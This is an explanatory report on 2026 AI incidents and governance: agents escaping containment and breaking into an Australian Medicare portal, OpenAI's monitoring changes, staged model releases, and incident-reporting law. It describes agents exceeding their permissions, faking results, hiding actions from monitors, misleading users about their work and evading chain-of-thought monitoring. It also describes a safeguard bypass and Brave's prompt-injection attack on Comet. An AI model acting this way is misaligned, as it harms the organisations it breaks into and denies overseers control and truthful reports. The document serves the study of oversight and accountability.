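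METR has since asked for investigations that outsiders lead or review, with permission to run the models and study their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that it has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models broke into real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. (A later section covers legal duties to report such incidents.)

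### Changes to monitoring and training

OpenAI shut down the persistent research model in late July and restricted access to it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, whose staged release the next section describes, the rule covers all tool use.

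OpenAI has also changed its rule for severe alerts. It now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff had needed a reason to stop the test.

OpenAI also changed its training, because earlier training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack. When tools were missing or broken, models had sometimes earned a reward by finding an unauthorised way to finish the task. Such attempts became more common during one of the training runs that produced the persistent model. OpenAI now uses more graders that assess how a model completed a task and reward it for reporting that a task is broken. It is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to keep to their original permissions during long tasks.

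In September, after the new monitoring was in place, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training. OpenAI says a monitor detected the incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October without internet access. OpenAI responded much faster than in July, but the model had reached the internet despite two months of work on containment.

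OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Control Room must approve each research job before the model generates anything, and if Control Room fails, frontier models stop. Control Room can't shorten the time that people or monitors take to recognise a problem, which accounted for most of the delay in July.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A difficult route may still exist, which matters because the persistent model would spend days on difficult routes.

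An outside review by METR and Redwood also found weaknesses in the monitoring. They reported in October that agents could have used one flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. By then, OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

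In November, OpenAI said it was monitoring most uses of its models and all internal uses with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company had concluded that isolation alone couldn't contain highly capable models.

Stricter isolation also makes testing less realistic. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models in an "offline world", a large stored collection of web pages. Anthropic doubts that this can faithfully reproduce complex research on the web, according to the French magazine article *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* (2026). Keeping a model offline protects outsiders during training, but stored pages don't change or respond as live sites do, so training becomes less like actual use. A model might then access the live web for the first time when people start using it, which is a good reason to keep the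 first group of users small and watch what the model does.

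## Releasing frontier models in stages, from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

Developers can stage a release by limiting who may use a model or by publishing smaller versions of it first. OpenAI took the second approach in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2. Staging may help a developer learn how a model behaves, give defenders time to prepare for what the model makes possible, or limit how many people can use a dangerous ability. These purposes can conflict, because learning requires varied users as well as good records, and limiting access can reduce that variety.

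### GPT-2's four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model because it feared malicious uses. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the release of a much smaller version as an "experiment in responsible disclosure". According to MIT Technology Review, the company changed its position in May and began calling its plan a staged release. OpenAI published four versions over nine months, each with more parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) than the last.

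| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement and a research paper |
| May | 355 million | A collection of model outputs and a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models got larger. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

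By August, OpenAI had four research partners with access to both the 774-million version and the unreleased full model. Cornell University studied how readily people believed GPT-2's writing, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists and extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning, which is further training on new material. OpenAI said that these findings, people's use of the 774-million version, and the views of researchers and policymakers would influence its next decision.

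In Cornell's survey, the three largest versions of GPT-2 scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. The last increase was small, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model. Evidence gathered between stages therefore affected the next step, although OpenAI had not said beforehand what score would have stopped the release. However, Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector also caught only about 95% of the full model's text, well below the 99.9% or more that the company thought a detector would need in practice.

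OpenAI learned much less from the public's use of the models. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse", only some discussion of spam and phishing, and acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. People ran GPT-2 on their own machines, so OpenAI had no usage logs. A competent spammer would have left only the generated text as evidence, and OpenAI itself considered such text hard to identify.

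This supports the objection that the public stages taught OpenAI little about harm. The surveys, fine-tuning and detection research needed time and private access to the model, but not a public release. Critics had dismissed the staged release as a publicity stunt, while others in the field considered it a sensible precaution. It could only delay access to this kind of technology. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its plan partly to give later developers an example of a complete staged release.

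### Claude Mythos Preview: time for defenders

In early April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Only partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, could use it. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as well as more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it wanted to give defenders a "head start".

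*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them. Of those, about 62% were as serious as the model had rated them, 28% were real but less serious, and 9% were false alarms.

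Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it before an attacker finds it. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. The count was bound to be low that early, because a fix took two weeks on average and some fixes may not have been counted. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. The defenders' head start was therefore shorter in practice than the period of restricted access, especially for projects that depend on volunteers.

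On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic was in a hurry because it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

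Anthropic planned to delay general access until it had much stronger safeguards, and on 2 June it said it had not yet developed them. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, with stronger safeguards added. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, so the change was less sudden than the two announcements suggest. But neither Glasswing announcement specifies a test that the safeguards had to pass. The partners' results couldn't have provided such a test, because they showed how well the model found flaws, not how well Fable 5 would resist misuse.

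Anthropic still kept the two versions separate in November 2026, when it offered Fable 5.2 with safeguards and limited Mythos 5.2, which is the same model, to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says security teams and life scientists can apply for access through verification programmes.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI restricted one set of GPT-6 Astra's abilities rather than the whole model. On 1 September 2026 it announced that the model was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

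Under the plan in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of "alpha testers" would get the advanced cybersecurity abilities first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users would get a version that refuses much of this work. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), this version went to selected organisations on 3 September and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users and API customers "in the coming days". Fortune (2026) reported that approved Daybreak customers could use their version for common defensive tasks, while only certain partners got the most advanced abilities.

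OpenAI based the release mainly on tests it had already run. In one set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks, with opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. With its production safeguards off, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The result is encouraging, but Astra was also more likely than Sol to suspect it was being evaluated.

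*Path to Astra* doesn't say what OpenAI needed to see from the first users before giving others access. A few days of use by selected organisations might expose an obvious fault, but not one that takes weeks to develop. OpenAI did expect Astra's safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work than it wanted, and planned to use what it learned about these false alarms from wider use to adjust the safeguards after the launch.

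Google began releasing its most advanced model, Gemini 4 Argon, in a similar way on 30 September. Its Fairwind programme vetted organisations, limited access to approved teams and prohibited them from sharing or reselling that access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* quotes the product lead, Tulsee Doshi, as saying that starting this way gave Google more confidence in the model and got it to defenders quickly. Thousands of Google's employees were also using the model.

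Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reported that Google would widen access once it was convinced the model was robust enough. Thirteen days later, on 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses and consumers, though free users of the Gemini app had to wait. By then, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*, Google had more examples of the model's usefulness, with its engineers submitting over 35% more code written with agents and rolling back nearly a third fewer changes. These figures may justify buying access, but they don't show that the model is hard to misuse.

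### What decided the next stage

| Release | Main purposes of the first stage | Stated basis for wider access | Time until wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learning, and time for society to prepare | Partners' findings, signs of misuse and outside advice | Nine months until the full model |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Time for defenders and limited exposure | Much stronger safeguards | About two months until Fable 5 |
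| GPT-6 Astra | Limited exposure to advanced cyber abilities | OpenAI's assessment of its safeguards | A few days planned for the general version |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Time for defenders and more confidence in the model | Google's judgement that the model was robust enough | 13 days |

No developer's announcement of these releases set a numerical threshold that the earlier stage had to meet. OpenAI came closest with GPT-2, when it named the kinds of evidence it would consider and later said which result had influenced it. In the 2026 releases, wider access depended mostly on safeguards that the developer was building at the same time.

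This was reasonable if the main purpose was to protect people, because keeping Mythos Preview away from criminals is justified even if the developer learns nothing from the model's partners. But the partners' experience then provides little evidence that a general release will be safe. A developer that wanted such evidence would need to plan for it. For example, it could decide in advance to widen access only after 100,000 agent sessions with no more than two serious unauthorised actions. Outsiders could then see whether it had followed its rule.

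### Why early users are a poor sample

Even a strict threshold would apply only to the people in the early stage, who differ from later users in ways that hide problems.

Vetting deliberately keeps out the people most likely to misuse a model, so a lack of misuse among the remaining users is almost no evidence of how the excluded people would behave. Project Glasswing had about 200 organisations after its expansion. If none of them misused the model, the 3/n rule would put the rate of misuse among similar organisations below about 1.5%. It would put no limit on the rate among the public, even if many more vetted organisations joined.

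Early users are also unusually skilled. A security engineer is likely to run an agent on an isolated copy of a system, give it precise instructions and read its commands. A small shop owner may give the same agent access to the only copy of the customer records and ask it to "tidy up the server". Most users who lost data to GPT-5.6 Sol had given it full access to their computers. Experts also recognise wrong answers that would mislead a beginner. Their skill helps them find out what a model can do, as Mozilla's results show, but they encounter less of the ordinary confusion that causes trouble later.

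Users with early access also know that the developer is watching and can end their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* says this might discourage them from publishing unflattering results. It suggests that a neutral board choose who receives early access, which would also bring in a wider range of uses. In 2026 developers still ran their own programmes, although Anthropic consulted the US government before expanding Glasswing.

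The public's reaction to Fable 5 showed how much testing with a group of partners can miss. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew some hidden limits on the model's capabilities one day after the launch, because AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic had chosen these limits itself, so the launch revealed the strength of users' objections rather than a technical fault. Glasswing partners were using a version with fewer safeguards, so they were a poor group for testing how the public version would feel to use.

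### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 became completely unavailable three days after its launch. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

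Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after Anthropic received the order.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government issued the order after learning of the researchers' report.

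Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. When it repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that these particular examples gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have let the model do. The government's reasoning is known mostly through Anthropic.

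Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Anthropic does not say how many more. It had already set Fable 5's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, about 18 days after its withdrawal. The government had already let some US organisations regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The order had taken the model away from defenders as well as possible attackers. Anthropic was still negotiating access for partners in other countries when Fable 5 returned.

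The dispute also showed that there was no agreed standard for when a bypass is serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting one. Their initial proposal would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Under this proposal, Anthropic would presumably have kept Fable 5 available while it trained the new classifier.

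### GPT-6.1 Astra: stopped before release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it before users received it. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was less likely to give up on hard tasks, but it did worse in other respects. In internal tests, it sometimes misled users about what it had done or went beyond its instructions without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* adds that it occasionally used outside tools and services when doing so could be risky.

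On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work. OpenAI found the problem through pre-deployment evaluation, without any customer losing data. It also acted on the finding, whereas in April 2025 it had overruled its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, and in July 2026 it had released GPT-5.6 Sol despite forecasting more unwanted actions.

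OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks after shelving its predecessor, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the new model also reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, but paying subscribers and API customers could use it at launch.

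It is hard to tell how fully OpenAI corrected the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. The GPT-6.2 system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which resembles one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. As thezvi points out, similar scores are less reassuring if the tests have become more misleading. Jain gave no figure for OpenAI's standard, so outsiders can't check whether GPT-6.2 met it comfortably or whether OpenAI changed it.

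### Why published weights cannot be rolled back

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran on servers that the company or its cloud partners controlled. Every request went through those servers, so nobody could use the model once they stopped responding. Anthropic could also add a new classifier on the servers, and it applied to every user as soon as the model returned.

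A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. If OpenAI had found serious misuse of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in September 2019, it could have deleted the download page and held back the full model, but the copies on other people's computers would have remained, and anyone with a copy could have passed it on. A safer replacement wouldn't have solved the problem, because the people misusing the old version would have had no reason to switch.

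Safeguards are also easier to remove once a model's weights are published. A user can leave out a separate classifier, and can fine-tune the model to change what it will write, much as Middlebury's researchers did with GPT-2.

Publishing smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, limits the damage each release can do, but a release can't be undone. A developer can instead run the full model on its own servers for a while and publish the weights only if nothing goes badly wrong. Stability AI began this way in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

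## Incident reports: the duties to report and the Australian Medicare case

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but only after someone notices that it is doing harm. If the developer notices first, everyone else depends on it to report the incident. In 2026 OpenAI waited four weeks to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a government website. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Australia's parliament that the decision to notify was at the company's discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

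### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it never intended to release. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics, according to a company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

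The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, and used this to read internal files and create a small test file. The portal provides aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records.

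The table uses Australian time. Most of the dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), citing the Guardian, adds the contacts with the signals agency and OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Known reason for the delay before this step |
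|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff recorded the breach | OpenAI began reviewing old runs only after the Hugging Face breach in July |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | OpenAI wanted to finish investigating first |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Agency staff read the email | It went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day |
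| 15 September | The agency confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | A weekend passed before staff began validating the report |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach | Not explained |
| 22 September | The agency first asked OpenAI for details | Not explained |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach | |

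Journalists usually report that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the government. They count from the American date of the breach (18 June) to the Australian date of the email. The gap is 83 days when both dates are in the same time zone, whether American or Australian.

Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. Better monitoring could have shortened this part of the delay, but a duty to report couldn't have. OpenAI says its current monitors would have detected the activity and alerted staff for an urgent review. The government might also have detected it independently. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government's systems hadn't. Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reports that auditors had already judged Services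 Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective".

OpenAI chose to wait the next 29 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributes the time to "validating and investigating the facts". Its review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and a mistaken warning would have wasted the agency's time. But the flaw was still there when Services Australia confirmed it on 15 September, so anyone else who had found it that summer could have used it too.

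The report was also inaccurate, despite the delay. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its public statement of 28 September, it said the model had retrieved some. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no need to replace the credentials.

Early accounts of the other affected websites also needed correcting. When the government announced the breach, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agents' use of three other sites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health department reporting system. They had also tried and failed to get around access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare.

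OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that "our response here was not good enough" and that it was better to inform people even with partial information. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that the company promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company would have reported such a breach within days.

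A separate government review produced 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them on 10 November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government withheld the review's findings, apparently for national security reasons. The public therefore still doesn't know why the portal's defences missed the agent. The police have not opened a criminal investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

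### What the laws require

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
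| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | Set by each country, up to the same limits for breaches of a provider's main duties |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
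| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

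The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay" under Article 55. A developer has 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the other harms. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

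Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to monitor them after sale under a written plan. Articles 72 and 73 were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

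California's definition of a critical safety incident covers four cases:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, such as an AI-run cyberattack that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

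### Would these laws have covered the Medicare breach?

Probably none of the reporting duties would have required a report of the Australian Medicare case. SB 53 was in force and covers models that a developer uses only internally, so it could apply to an unreleased model. But nobody died or was injured, and OpenAI's account describes an agent that got around the portal's restrictions rather than one that deceived OpenAI. The RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, and its similar definition would raise the same difficulty.

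Under the EU Act, reading aggregate statistics is unlikely to count as serious harm. The Act also exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. That exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though, and a regulator could argue that sending an agent onto the live web is such a test. Article 73 is even less likely to apply, since the agent wasn't a high-risk system and the breach happened outside the EU.

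The Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches comes closest to covering this case. If it applied, and OpenAI had learned of the breach on 12 August, the report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before the email. But the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and none of these duties requires a developer to notify the organisation its agent broke into, even though that organisation has to fix the vulnerability.

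Australia is considering a broader trigger for mandatory reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. This wording doesn't require injury or damage, so it would cover the Medicare breach. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it quickly.

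A trigger this broad could also produce more reports than anyone can read. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious actions in GPT-6 Astra's simulated coding tasks at a rate that would produce about 630 flags a day if the model did a million tasks a day. A workable law might require immediate notice when an agent enters someone else's system, and only a periodic count of less serious misbehaviour.

### From a report to a better test

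A report can prevent a repeat of the incident only if engineers can turn it into something they can test. Before that, staff triage the report by deciding how serious it is, who needs to know and whether the danger continues. In the Medicare case, the urgent question was whether the server was still open to attack, and answering it didn't require explaining the agent's behaviour.

Engineers then try to reproduce the failure. They might build a copy of the portal with the same flaw, give the model the same question about skin medicines, and run it many times, because one run without a break-in would prove little. If the agent breaks in on 5% of attempts, they would need about 60 runs under the 3/n rule.

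A test that contains only this portal would show little about how the agent behaves on other websites. A better evaluation varies the website, the flaw and the question, and includes tasks whose answers aren't public, which the agent passes by reporting that it couldn't find the answer. Engineers can train on some of these variations and keep others back to test whether the model has learned to respect access controls in general. After the fix, they repeat the held-back tests and watch real use for the same behaviour, as OpenAI did with sycophancy in GPT-5.

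*Agentic Browser Security*, published in August 2025 by the browser maker Brave, describes a flaw in Comet, a rival browser from Perplexity with an AI assistant. An attacker could hide instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant followed the instructions, fetched a one-time login code from the user's email and posted it publicly.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later. Brave tested it the next day and found it incomplete. On 13 August the attack appeared to fail, and a week later Brave published an account of the flaw. Brave then tested again, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully prevented this kind of attack, and sent another report. Without those repeated tests, both companies might have considered the problem solved on 27 July. Brave had a commercial interest in finding faults in a competitor,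 but its report gave the steps of the attack, which Perplexity could check.

### How much the records miss

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors rely on published accounts of each event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in news articles. Because both rely on published accounts, neither could have listed the Medicare breach during the 97 days before Albanese announced it. If OpenAI and another organisation it has notified both keep an incident private, the incident may never appear in either collection.

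Researchers can better measure what voluntary reporting misses in medicine, where they can compare the reports with other records of what happened to patients. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. The median was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

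We can't assume the 94% figure applies to AI. Doctors know that drugs have side effects and have an established place to report them, whereas a person who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never connect the result with the chatbot. But AI developers can search their logs for failures that nobody has reported. No comparable set of studies exists for AI.

Even in medicine, estimates of under-reporting vary too widely to be used to correct the counts. In the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% of reactions went unreported, so a hundred reports could represent anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 reactions.

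An incident count also can't be converted to a rate without knowing how much people used the system. Suppose agent A has 40 reported incidents and agent B has 10. If A ran 20 million sessions and B ran one million, A's rate is 2 per million and B's is 10 per million, so B is five times as likely to fail despite having fewer reports. The same problem affects trends. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. AI use was also growing quickly, so the risk per use could have fallen while the count rose.

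Drug regulators partly avoid this problem by comparing kinds of report. For AI agents, a regulator could compute

ratio = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)].

Here a is the number of reports about agent A that concern unauthorised access, and b is the number of other reports about A. For all other agents, the corresponding numbers are c and d. If 20 of the 200 reports about A concern unauthorised access, compared with 30 of 3,000 for the others, the ratio is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. Heavy use of A increases both a and b, so its effect on the ratio largely cancels out. A ratio of 10 is a reason to investigate A, but it isn't a failure rate. Publicity can distort the ratio, since news of one break-in may lead people to report similar ones.

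AI developers could supply the missing denominators, because they know how many sessions they run. California requires reports to include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but not the number of sessions. The denominator should also count only runs in which the incident could have happened. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, but if most of them had no internet access, dividing break-ins by total runs would make the agents that did have access look far safer than they were.

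### Reports from outsiders

People outside the company, such as customers and independent researchers, are the first to notice many flaws. Software companies have long invited reports of security holes, but a researcher who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may have nowhere to send the finding. Testing for such flaws can also break a company's terms of service, and the company may close the researcher's account.

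*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, and disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs. It also proposes a coordination centre to pass reports to every company affected, since a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow agreed rules, an arrangement known as a safe harbour.

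The work involved is a serious objection. Somebody has to read each report and try to reproduce it, and an open invitation attracts duplicates and mistakes. A standard form with the exact prompt, the model version and the number of successful attempts would make sorting easier, but people would still have to do the repairs. Those were already too much for some of the open-source maintainers who received Claude Mythos Preview's findings.

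An attacker could also abuse a safe harbour by claiming to be a researcher. The rules can reduce this risk by forbidding access to other people's data and requiring prompt, private disclosure.

Liability is the main deterrent to a company reporting its own failures. Some of the Australian recommendations could reduce that deterrent, while others could increase it. One is for the government to explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how the government can use information that a company shares about a cyberattack. Another suggestion is criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and possibly an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model. The AI researcher Toby Walsh supports criminal liability because he thinks these companies are too rich for fines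 to deter them. But OpenAI found the Medicare breach by looking at old logs, and a manager who might face prosecution has a reason not to look at them closely.

US aviation has a compromise that AI regulators could copy. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't enforce the rules. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI law could protect prompt reports while still punishing companies for concealing an incident or for negligence that investigators establish from other evidence.

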